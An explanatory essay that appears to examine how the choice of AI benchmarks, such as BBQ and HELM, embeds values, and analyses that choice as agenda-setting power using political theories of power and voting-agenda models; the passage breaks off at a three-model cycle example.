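# Benchmark selection as agenda-setting power: who decides which values AI is tested for

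## What a benchmark is and where values enter it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most items pair a question or task with an expected answer, so a computer can mark thousands of responses quickly. Aspen Digital, a branch of the Aspen Institute, describes benchmarks in its primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025) as a type of standardized test, with the familiar risk that builders will "teach to the test". One current benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam. Its designers crowdsourced graduate-level questions from many disciplines after complaints that existing benchmarks were too easy and too narrow.

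A single benchmark reveals little about a general-purpose system, so testers run many. An evaluation suite is the set of benchmarks and other tests that someone runs or reports on a system. Developers usually publish theirs in a system card, a document that reports tests of a model, most often at its release. The suite in a 2026 system card from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes tests on finding software vulnerabilities, child safety, disordered eating, political even-handedness and election integrity.

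An evaluation is first-party when a developer tests its own system and third-party when an outside body does the testing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *BBQ* page gives a July 2025 result for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a test of social bias. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In about half of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%.

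A leaderboard is a public table that lists systems in order of score. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, ranks language models by their mean score on tests in Arabic. A composite index combines several benchmarks under one heading, usually as one number. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Artificial Analysis Index, named after the firm that compiles it.

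### Four points of entry

A value is something people think should count in judging an AI system, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy, low energy use or animal welfare. Values enter a benchmark at four points: the choice of what to test, the labelling of correct answers, the scoring of responses and the weighting of scores against each other. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, where values enter at all four points. The benchmark is still in use, and Anthropic's 2026 system card has a section on it.

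BBQ consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions generated from hand-written templates. Each question follows a short passage about people from different social groups. In the "ambiguous" version, the passage lacks the information needed to answer, and in the "disambiguated" version, an extra sentence or two supplies it. One item, about a grandfather and his grandson, asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The model can choose the grandfather, the grandson or "can't be determined".

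BBQ covers nine social categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. It also covers two combinations, race with gender and race with socio-economic status. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the nine categories as relevant to the United States. BBQ omits caste, a major basis of discrimination in India. It also omits occupation, which affects later work that relies on it. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in language models, notes that BBQ has no profession category and reports results for gender, nationality and religion instead. BBQ's creators based every template on a documented bias, which excludes invented stereotypes but also real ones that nobody has documented yet.

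Someone then has to decide which answer is right. BBQ labels "can't be determined" as correct when the passage gives no evidence. Most readers will agree, but the label reflects a moral judgment as well as a logical one, because it treats a guess based on group membership as an error even where such guesses would often be true. A designer who wanted the most probable guess would label the same items differently. A model that always answered "can't be determined" would get full marks on the ambiguous questions and fail the disambiguated ones, where the passage gives the answer. Labels in other benchmarks can be factually wrong. Aspen Digital reports that researchers found wrong or unsupportable answers to about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

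For scoring, BBQ's makers proposed two accuracy figures, one for each kind of passage, and two bias scores. The bias score for disambiguated passages starts from the answers other than "unknown" and looks at the share that match the stereotype:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −1, where every such answer goes against the stereotype, to +1, where every one follows it. The score for ambiguous passages is the same quantity multiplied by (1 − accuracy), so a model that rarely guesses scores near zero.

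Two models can have the same accuracy but different bias scores. Suppose each faces 100 ambiguous questions and answers "can't be determined" 80 times. In the remaining 20 answers, the first model picks the stereotyped person 15 times and the second 10 times. Accuracy is 80% for both, but the bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.1 for the first and zero for the second. The UK AI Security Institute scores BBQ by accuracy alone, which cannot distinguish these two models. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) keeps the bias scores but replaces accuracy with F1, which balances false alarms against misses. Accuracy on the ambiguous items shows how often a model picks a person without enough evidence, and the bias score adds whether those picks tend to follow the stereotype or go against it, so people who worry about different harms will want different figures.

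Weighting is the easiest of the four to overlook. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists the number of BBQ items in each category, from 864 on sexual orientation to 15,960 on race combined with gender. A plain average over all items therefore gives sexual orientation 1.5% of the weight and race with gender 27%, whereas averaging the eleven category scores would give each about 9%. The imbalance probably arose because more group labels fit the slots in some templates than in others. It affects the score even if nobody judged one kind of prejudice to be eighteen times as important as another. The UK institute's published accuracy of 76.6% for GPT-4o mini rests on 3,680 items, exactly the number in BBQ's age category. The match suggests that the run contained only age questions, in which case the other ten categories had no weight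 in the score.

### The argument against neutral benchmarks

Better design could fix some of this, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Making Intelligence* that it cannot remove values from a benchmark entirely. They draw on the long dispute over IQ tests, particularly the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of it. In their view, intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent, like calling her open-minded, describes how she tends to behave and also praises her. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence therefore means deciding which abilities deserve praise, and facts alone cannot settle that.

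Some psychologists have tried to avoid the difficulty by replacing the word "intelligence" with a statistic. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman's *g* is the hidden factor researchers estimate from this correlation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* helps only at the most general level. Researchers still disagree about the narrower families of ability beneath it, and some worry that *g* itself varies with the set of tests used to calculate it. Calculating *g* also doesn't establish that it matters. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict health, schooling and careers, but these outcomes count as confirmation because people already care about them.

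Like an IQ score, a benchmark result both describes a system (it answered so many items correctly) and evaluates it (it did better than its rival). Values enter when designers choose and weight the tasks, and when they decide which performance outside the test a score should predict. The paper also describes path dependence, in which early choices lock in later ones. When schools sort children by IQ and give high scorers more resources, they help produce the gaps that later tests detect. Similarly, benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money and researchers to neural networks, which then do better on benchmarks.

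Path dependence is the weaker part of the case. It shows that benchmarks have consequences, but a neutral instrument could have consequences too. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also concede that nobody knows how the neglected methods would have fared with equal investment. They reply that once designers know about the effect, going along with it is a choice. The argument from task choice and weighting doesn't depend on that reply. It also leaves some room for neutrality, because after designers have settled the background questions, only evidence should decide how a system performed.

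*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications and also concludes that no benchmark is neutral. But the review selected works that criticize benchmarks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many publications.

Values can enter a benchmark even when no one disputes its answers. Whether 91 is a prime number does not depend on anybody's values, but the decision to rank AI systems by such questions rests on a view of how much mathematical skill should count. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) ranked language models on nine sets of tasks, with two on mathematics and one each on law, medicine and translation. Someone with other priorities could change those proportions without altering a single answer key. The marking also involved a judgement. *HELM Lite* penalized correct answers in the wrong format,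 on the ground that a program reading the output would need the right one, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed instructions less well.

The same distinction applies where the labels are medical facts. Aspen Digital describes AI models for dermatology that score highly on a widely used collection of skin images. When researchers tested popular models on another benchmark that splits the results by skin tone, the models performed significantly worse on darker skin. The researchers didn't need to dispute any diagnosis to find this gap, only to decide that the comparison was worth making.

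### HELM and what became of it

Even if designers cannot avoid these choices, they can make them openly. The standard example is HELM, a benchmark built at Stanford and described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). Earlier suites mostly collected existing datasets and measured accuracy. The HELM team started from a taxonomy of possible uses and criteria, then chose 16 core uses and seven criteria: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations on 30 models. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core uses.

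The extra criteria revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. One large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result, but only 38.9% when the testers added disturbances such as typing errors. The most accurate model on a set of tweets did markedly worse on African American English than on White English.

Liang and colleagues also devoted a section to what was missing. They named languages other than English, clinical and financial text, speakers' age and socio-economic status, caste, user experience, and the ability to trace where a claim came from. They admitted using a toxicity scorer with "established flaws". They declined to merge the results into one ranking because they did not believe any single formula could reflect all values. This is unusually candid, but a list of gaps drawn from a taxonomy can include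 only what the taxonomy's makers thought of.

In December 2023, much of the same team narrowed the approach in HELM Lite, which covered only capabilities. Liang and colleagues gave two practical reasons: companies no longer exposed the probabilities needed to measure calibration, and the simple fairness and robustness measures had tracked accuracy closely. The second reason is open to question, since the 2022 results had shown large drops for individual models despite the overall correlation. HELM Lite also gave a single ranking by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another, averaged over the tasks. The team was developing a separate safety benchmark with the industry consortium MLCommons.

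HELM then became a family of separate leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page says their subjects include medicine, finance, multilingual ability and compliance with regulation. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards receive no new evaluations. Broad evaluation continues in Anthropic's 2026 system card, which covers harms that HELM never measured. But the card gives bias its own benchmark in its own section. The HELM team had criticized this arrangement because it can turn everything except accuracy into an afterthought, and had wanted every criterion measured on every task.

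### Four acts of selection

The values in a benchmark affect how people judge AI systems only if somebody decides to use it after it is made. Making a test means writing the items, labels and scoring rule, as Parrish and colleagues did for BBQ. Adopting a test means deciding to run it, as the HELM team did by including BBQ in their suite. Reporting it means publishing the result, as Anthropic does in its system card. Requiring it means obliging others to run the test or meet a score. The EU's AI Act is a step towards this. According to Eriksson and colleagues, it gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and in classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk.

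Different people often perform these acts, and a value can drop out at any of them. There may be no test for it, or no one may run the test. A developer may run it and keep the result private, or publish the result one year and not the next because no rule requires publication. HELM's fairness measures dropped out at adoption when the team stopped running them in 2023, although they had worked on 30 models.

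## Whether choosing the tests is a form of power

The HELM team stopped running its fairness measures for practical reasons, and few people would call that one decision an exercise of power. A stronger claim concerns the pattern that many such decisions form. It rests on three premises:

1. Developers, buyers and regulators pay attention to only a few tests.
2. A small group decides which values those tests cover.
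3. Some people care about values that the tests leave out. They object, or would object if they knew, and they cannot easily get those values in.

According to this argument, if all three hold, the small group has agenda-setting power, meaning it can decide which questions or options are considered, as distinct from deciding between them.

The first premise is about behaviour, so a list of published scores cannot establish it. A developer might publish forty scores and train its models with none of them in mind. Better evidence would be a lab changing its training data to raise a score, a buyer choosing a model by its rank, or a regulator acting on a result. Evidence for the second premise would show who makes, adopts, reports and requires the tests, and how much these groups overlap. For example, hundreds of experts may write a benchmark's questions while one company decides whether to publish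 its model's score.

The third premise is the hardest to support. Complaints and failed proposals are evidence that people object, but we can only guess whether others would object if they knew until somebody informs them and asks. The phrase "cannot easily" also needs evidence, such as how much it costs to build a credible test, or how often outsiders have tried to get one adopted and failed.

In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that theories of hidden rule can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". The argument about benchmarks is open to the same complaint unless its defenders say what would count against it. Premise 1 would fail if labs ignored public scores when planning their work, and premise 3 would fail if outsiders regularly got new values into widely used benchmark suites.

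### Two faces of power

Dahl thought that researchers should look for power in open decisions. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he defined power as the ability to get someone to do what that person would not otherwise do. He applied the idea in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the most influential people to be those whose proposals succeeded. They were different people in each area, a finding that became known as the pluralist conclusion.

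A researcher could study AI tests in the same way. She would collect disputed decisions, such as which benchmarks a standards committee adopted, and count whose proposals passed. If companies won some disputes and civil-society groups won others, power would look widely spread. But the count would include only values that somebody had put forward. If nobody had proposed that the committee test for caste bias, for example, she would have no decision to record.

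Bachrach and Baratz (1962) made this objection to Dahl's study in *Two Faces of Power*, arguing that power has a second face, which people exercise when they keep a proposal from coming up for decision. They also thought each side's method was determining its results. Political scientists who studied decisions kept finding that power was dispersed, while sociologists who used other methods kept finding that a few people held it.

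Baldwin thinks that later writers have been unfair to Dahl. Dahl's 1957 definition of power is broad enough to cover agenda-setting, since keeping a proposal off the agenda is one way to get people to act differently. *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only the one that counted successful proposals and vetoes. On this reading, the two sides disagreed mainly about how to detect power. Others, such as the sociologist Domhoff, dislike that reading. In *Who Rules America?*, Domhoff quotes Dahl's demand that rivals examine "an array of specific cases" and accuses Dahl of turning a dispute about substance into one about method.

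For benchmarks, Baldwin's reading is more useful. Someone who accepts Dahl's definition can also accept the three-premise argument, provided agenda-setting power can be detected when it exists. *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* (Finger, 2019) compared two sets of measures for teachers' unions in US states. Measures of a union's ability to set the agenda correlated more strongly with policy outcomes than measures of its contact with legislators. They also better matched what people involved in the policy thought of the union's influence. This finding about unions is weak evidence about AI labs, but it suggests that agenda-setting power can be measured.

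### The strict definition of 1963

A year after their first article, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined power much more narrowly in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. By their definition, A has power over B when the two disagree about values or about what to do, and B complies with A's wishes for fear that A will otherwise take away something B values more than what B would gain by defying A.

Bachrach and Baratz explain the conditions for power with an armed sentry who orders strangers to halt. The first stranger is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the sentry has exercised no power. The second, a saboteur, charges the gate and dies. There is conflict but no compliance, so the sentry has again exercised no power. The third wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. Bachrach and Baratz say that this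 man has power over the sentry, who fires because he would face dishonour or prison for failing in his duty.

So nobody can own power the way people own guns. A's threat works only if B understands what A wants, sees the penalty as a loss, would mind that loss more than complying, and believes that A will carry out the threat. The penalty need not be violent, since the article counts any promised reward or penalty as a sanction, which could include a rejected paper or a lost contract.

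Bachrach and Baratz then distinguish power from four other reasons people may do what someone else wants. They illustrate all five with an imagined Southern town whose white residents face a court order to desegregate.

| Term | Why A gets B's compliance, or fails to | Residents of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Power | B fears a penalty | Officials afraid of a contempt charge, businessmen afraid of a boycott |
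| Authority | B finds the demand reasonable by B's own values | Moderates who accept the ruling, or at least the court's right to make it |
| Influence | B changes course without a threat and without being convinced by reasons | People who think the ruling wrong but follow neighbours they respect |
| Manipulation | B goes along without recognizing that anyone is asking for anything | People who conform with little awareness of the issue |
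| Force | B refuses, and A applies the penalty | Defiant officials whom the court jails |

The article's account of manipulation is inconsistent. It describes manipulation in the text as a kind of force that involves a conflict of values, but in the table that sorts the townspeople it classifies manipulation as involving no conflict. The difference matters for AI buyers, as one of the cases below shows.

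Compliance can also mislead an observer. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes, Congress will pass them all, but the president's perfect record will be no evidence of power over Congress. A benchmark designer who builds only what large labs are willing to run may have an equally good record. In that case, wide adoption is better evidence of the labs' preferences than of the designer's power. Bachrach and Baratz mention the opposite mistake in a footnote, where someone may give in to a demand that nobody was making or a threat that nobody meant to carry out.

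### Four cases

Legally required tests come closest to the strict definition of power. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to use standardized methods to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reads Article 15 of the Act as making benchmarks compulsory for high-risk systems too. A company is responding to power if it would rather skip the tests but runs them to stay in the European market, but not if it would have run them anyway. If a company refuses and the regulator takes its product off the market, the regulator has used force. Whoever wrote the test questions does not hold the power in any of these cases, unless the regulator has named that particular test.

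A test that reviewers expect is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher thinks a standard benchmark is badly flawed but runs it because she expects reviewers to reject her paper otherwise. If she is right, this is power, and the reviewers hold it jointly even if they have never met. If they would never have asked for the benchmark, she has given in to a threat that did not exist. If she instead runs it because leading labs do and she wants to be like them, this is influence. All three papers would contain the same scores, so counting published results cannot distinguish these cases. Bachrach and Baratz accept that their approach requires judgements about motive, which they compare to courts inferring intent from behaviour.

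Many teams adopt a test because they think it is a good one. In the 1963 terms, the test's makers then have authority, which lasts as long as people believe that good reasons support it. OpenAI's treatment of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, fits this description, because the company stopped running it once those reasons no longer held. Branford and Kraft point to OpenAI's published explanation, which included evidence that leading models had seen some of the test material in training.

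Other tests have stayed in use after the reasons for using them weakened. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tests whether a model produces hateful text, relies on Google's Perspective API to score the answers. Branford and Kraft report that it became the accepted standard for toxicity despite well-documented biases, and that large evaluation suites included it. Bachrach and Baratz use the term "false authority" for cases where people comply with a demand because they wrongly believe there are good reasons for it. If those people discover the mistake but keep complying to avoid a sanction, authority has turned into power. Neither case fits the HELM team, which knew about the scorer's flaws and used it anyway, probably because it had nothing better.

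The last case is a buyer who never learns what was untested. A hospital might compare two models by their published scores, none of which covers patients who write in dialect. The hospital does not overlook dialect out of fear or because anyone asked it to. If the developer had run such a test and hidden a bad result, this would be manipulation. If no one had thought of testing for dialect, the case would fit none of the five categories, since there would be no A who wanted anything from the hospital. Branford and Kraft call the buyer's position epistemic powerlessness, in which people's practical decisions depend on evaluations that they cannot contest, audit or reinterpret.

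The strict definition fits best where a value is already in dispute and someone can punish a refusal, and worst where nobody has noticed the value, which is where exclusion is likely to last longest. Bachrach and Baratz covered such situations with a separate concept, the nondecision, in which a grievance never comes up for decision. Agenda-setting power, as the three-premise argument uses the term, is also wider than their "power" because it requires no threat. The argument would need a fourth premise, about sanctions, to show that benchmark choosers have power in the strict sense over the people they leave out, and that premise would be false in the hospital's case.

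### Does voluntary adoption make it legitimate?

In *Evaluation for Change*, a paper about research on language technology, Bommasani (2022) accepts that benchmarks carry power and defends it. He distinguishes two ways of thinking about an evaluation: as a lens for studying existing models, which succeeds if people understand the models better, and as a force that pushes researchers towards some goal, which succeeds if they change what they work on. A few researchers design each benchmark, which raises the worry that they impose their values on everyone else. But a benchmark gets its force from other people's decision to use it, and its designers cannot make anyone do so. Since early adopters choose freely, Bommasani concludes that the power is generally legitimate, at least at first.

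Bommasani acknowledges that an established benchmark is hard to dislodge, even when there are strong reasons to drop it. Reviewers expect a new model to be compared with older ones. Some older models are not public and others are laborious to run again, so the easiest comparison uses the tests in earlier papers. In the terms of 1963, a relationship that began as authority can become one of power. Bommasani suggested that continually updated evaluations would help and included HELM's successive versions among his examples, but HELM's leaderboards stopped receiving new evaluations in 2026.

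A larger gap in the defence is that it does not cover people who never had a say. Bommasani's early adopters are researchers and developers, and their consent may settle whether benchmark makers have wronged them. But BBQ has no items on caste, and a lab that freely adopts it cannot consent to that omission on behalf of Dalits in India. Power can also be legitimate and still be power, as when an elected government controls its parliament's agenda. So if Bommasani is right, the people who choose benchmarks may still have agenda-setting power but do nothing wrong by using it.

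His other claim, which bears more directly on premise 1, was that money, computing power and engineering support steered research on language models far more than evaluation did. Developers planned their models with scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as resources grow. Evaluation entered these plans mostly as one narrow measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers also reported few tests in common. Across 32 papers that introduced language models, only RTE, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, appeared in more than half. Bommasani thought RTE was popular because it was the only dataset in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known test suites. If so, the people who assembled the suites had more effect on RTE's adoption than the people who wrote it.

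Some of this is out of date in 2026. Bommasani wrote that regulation had had little or no visible effect on how companies deployed most language technology. The AI Act now imposes legal duties to evaluate, and Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds, which they check with internal tests. A test result can therefore delay or block a product, at least on paper. Such results get a different kind of attention from those reported in a research paper, which strengthens premise 1 for regulators and for the labs' own safety teams. The premise gains less support for public benchmarks, because the thresholds usually depend on tests that the companies choose or run themselves.

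It is difficult to say whether resources still matter more than evaluation, because the two have become harder to separate. Bommasani hoped that benchmarks would become cheaper to make, since models no longer needed thousands of training examples for each test. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) expect them to become more expensive. As models improve, only questions near the limit of what they can do still separate the best ones. Few experts can write such questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster as the questions get harder. They conclude that whoever controls benchmarks gains "epistemic power" over the public story of AI progress.

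The rising cost is an assumption in their formal model, and their evidence on expert pay comes from micro1, a vendor in the market for such experts. But the general point is plausible, and some cases fit it. OpenAI, for example, funded the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and later advertised its o3 model with the results. Bommasani contrasted money, which is unevenly distributed, with evaluation, which can be more open and plural, but much of that contrast disappears when someone has to pay for the evaluation.

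### Harm without a culprit

Branford and Kraft offer the strongest reply to the argument from voluntary adoption. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that serious injustice can result when many people follow accepted rules and none of them does anything plainly wrong. In their best example, the questions in several popular benchmarks are disproportionately about Western subjects. Collecting good training data about other regions costs money and barely raises a model's scores, so a lab with a limited budget has reason to skip it. The resulting model contains less information about those regions, and its benchmark scores don't reveal the gap. Yet the benchmark designer who writes about what she knows, the lab that spends carefully and the buyer who picks the top scorer can all defend their choices.

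If this is right, the result is not necessarily acceptable just because each adoption was voluntary. Branford and Kraft go further and find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking. Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to raise scores and a few rich companies collect most of the benefit. Marginalization shuts out groups that cannot afford to compete or whose work, for instance on less widely spoken languages, earns little recognition. Powerlessness affects people who take part but have no say over the terms. Cultural imperialism treats one group's standards as everyone's.

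The training-data example describes a mechanism that someone could check against labs' records. The charge of exploitation is weaker, because a researcher who competes for a high score may gain a reputation and a job from it, and Branford and Kraft do not measure how much each party gains.

Even the good examples don't quite establish agenda-setting power. Under premise 2, a small group decides, but if an exclusion emerged from thousands of separate choices, perhaps nobody decided it. Young marked this difference by using "oppression" for social arrangements that hold back people's development and "domination" for exclusion from decision-making. Agenda-setting power over tests looks more like domination. Branford and Kraft think one could make a case for domination, but for lack of space they argue only for oppression.

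Branford and Kraft offer a way to repair the premise. Following the philosopher Maeve McKeown, they separate three kinds of structural injustice. In the pure kind, no one intends the harm or takes advantage of it. In the avoidable kind, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to. In the deliberate kind, they maintain it for their own gain. Branford and Kraft put benchmarking in the avoidable category because, they argue, large labs and well-funded institutions could change current practice. A company can be able to decide what others consider without ever having done so. It therefore has agenda-setting power if it could add a value to its test suite and expect competitors, buyers and journalists to follow, even if it never thinks about doing so.

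This version of premise 2 can also be tested by checking whether other labs follow within a few months when a leading lab adds or drops a benchmark. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified is a reasonable first case. If other labs dropped the test only because they had independently found the same flaw, the decision would be weak evidence of power. The evidence would be clearer if one lab began to report on a value for no technical reason and rivals then copied it. Branford and Kraft assert that the large players have this capacity but give no examples of such a change spreading.

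### What a simulation can add

Dave and colleagues approached the first premise differently, by simulating a market for AI tests. The simulation, made mostly at Stanford, contains six AI companies, an organization that publishes benchmarks, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders in some runs, while in others all decisions follow fixed rules.

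Every AI system in the simulation has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark is a set of weights on these abilities, and its score is the weighted sum plus some noise. The companies cannot see the weights directly. They start with a rough idea of them and revise it as scores come in. Each company then aims its research at a mixture of two goals:

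research target = 0.8 × what the company thinks benchmarks reward + 0.2 × what its users seem to want

Users have weights too, which represent what they need. Their satisfaction depends on the system's real abilities, whatever its published score. The 13 benchmarks in the main suite give a different picture of what matters from the one users would give:

| Ability | Average weight in the benchmarks | Weight in users' needs |
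|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 at the start |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 at the start |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 at the start |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.22 by the end |

Companies that follow the benchmarks therefore invest more in reasoning and coding than users think they should. Over a run, their systems become skewed towards the abilities that the benchmarks emphasise.

In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues tested what happens when the organization keeps its test items and weights private, which many evaluators recommend as a defence against companies that train for the test. They measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it most closely matches. With language models making the decisions, moving from fully public to fully private tests narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered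 instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

This happens because private items in the simulation measure a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. The clinical benchmark mostly tests knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. Its private version moves some of that weight to reasoning, where the companies are strong because the whole suite has rewarded it. If a system's reasoning ability is 0.7 and its knowledge is 0.5, moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02 without serving its clinical users any better. The rest of the suite also affects the result. When Dave and colleagues began the rule-based runs with a suite that already included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. This bears on premise 2 because it suggests that the people who assemble a suite can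 change what a score on one benchmark means without changing that benchmark.

Dave and colleagues rightly claim only that their simulation generates hypotheses. They set the benchmark weights by hand, patterned on real tests. They based the users' needs on evidence about what different professions do with AI, but used their judgement to turn that evidence into numbers. The mismatch in the table is therefore an input to the simulation, and no one has measured it in the real market. They also did not check whether any real benchmark's private items shift credit the way theirs do. The simulation leaves out companies' internal safety tests, which now affect release decisions.

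The important number for premise 1 is the 0.8 in the research target. Dave and colleagues fixed it for every company in every run, so they assumed that developers pay close attention to benchmarks, and the simulation cannot be evidence that they do. It does support the claim that if developers give tests that much weight, and the tests favour different abilities from the ones users need, then a choice about the suite can affect what everyone else gets. Finding the real figure would require seeing how labs divide their research budgets and how often a disappointing score changes the plan. As Dave and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot observe how labs allocate their research.

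## Agenda control: how the choice of tests decides the ranking

Choosing the tests gives someone power over a ranking only if a different choice would have changed the ranking. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem in voting. They call it agenda control, which means determining an outcome by choosing which options people compare, in what order or with what weight. Much of their theory applies to AI leaderboards, though some of it depends on features that only votes have.

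### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a local referendum on public spending. Only one official, whom they call the setter, can propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, the status quo, which the law usually fixes. The setter knows what the voters want and would like the largest budget they will pass.

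Suppose the status quo is 0 and the median voter wants to spend 4. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, a budget of 8 is as bad for her as 0, so she will accept 7.9. Everyone who wants to spend more than she does will accept it too, and together they form a majority. The setter therefore gets almost twice what the median voter wanted. If two candidates had offered competing budgets, both would have moved towards 4.

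The setter's power depends on how bad the fallback is. With a status quo of 3, she can get no more than about 5, and with a status quo of 4 or above she can get no increase at all. Romer and Rosenthal concluded, surprisingly, that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the threat of ending up with nothing disappears. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended partly on a figure from 1916. They expected districts with a low figure to spend more, other things being equal.

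The figure of 8 assumes that voters dislike both kinds of error equally. In another example, about replacing an old bridge, Romer and Rosenthal found that which voter decides the outcome depends on the quality of the old bridge, and that it is not always the median voter. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) later acknowledged that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But relaxing an assumption doesn't always weaken the setter. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make several proposals in turn, adapting each to the result of the last vote. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo, even when voters think ahead.

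A similar situation could arise if only one organization published a broad comparison of medical AI models. A hospital might think the ranking gave far too much weight to exam questions and too little to conversations with patients, but still prefer it to guessing. The worse the hospital's alternatives, the further the ranking could be from what it wanted before it stopped using the ranking.

### Gatekeeping

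Some people control an agenda without proposing anything, through gatekeeping, which is the right to keep a proposal from a vote. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, reportedly punished disloyal members by refusing to schedule their bills.

A gatekeeper may block a change that she partly agrees with. Suppose spending is 0, a committee would like 1, and the full legislature would amend any bill to 4. Because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4, the committee sends no bill and spending stays at 0, although most legislators want 4. The operator of a leaderboard can similarly leave a fairness test out of her average, though she cannot stop other people from writing one.

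### Adding a test to an average

Suppose model A scores 90 in coding, 90 in maths and 50 in fairness, and model B scores 80, 80 and 75. The leader depends on which tests go into the average:

| Tests in the average | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, maths | 90 | 80 | A |
| Coding, maths, fairness | 76.7 | 78.3 | B |
| Coding, maths, fairness, a near-copy of the maths test | 80 | 78.75 | A |

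On the near-copy, A again scores 90 and B 80. It adds almost no information about either model, but it cuts the weight of fairness from 33% to 25%. If w is the weight of fairness, A's lead is:

10 × (1 − w) − 25 × w = 10 − 35w

A is ahead whenever w is below 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who wanted A to win could add the second maths test without mentioning fairness, and someone who added it only because they thought maths deserved more thorough testing would produce the same result.

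Adding a single test is most likely to change the leader when the suite is small or the average scores are close. If A leads by an average of d points on n equally weighted tests, B takes the lead only by winning the new test by more than n × d points. Here, B needed to win the fairness test by more than 20 points and won it by 25. With the same average lead in a suite of ten tests, B would have to win by more than 100 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

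The operator also chooses how to combine the scores. If it counts the tests each model wins, A beats B by two to one, however badly A does on fairness. HELM Lite uses a related rule, mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across tests. With only A and B on the leaderboard, A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Now add two weaker models: C, which scores 70 in coding, 70 in maths and 60 in fairness, and D, which scores 65, 65 and 55. Both lose to A in coding and maths but beat it in fairness, and both lose to B on every test. A stays at 67% while B rises to 78% and takes first place, although the tests and both models' scores are unchanged. A plain average would have kept A and B in the same order.

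### Cycles

With three models, comparing two at a time can fail to produce a ranking at all:

| Test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Maths | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Fairness | 80 | 70 | 90 |

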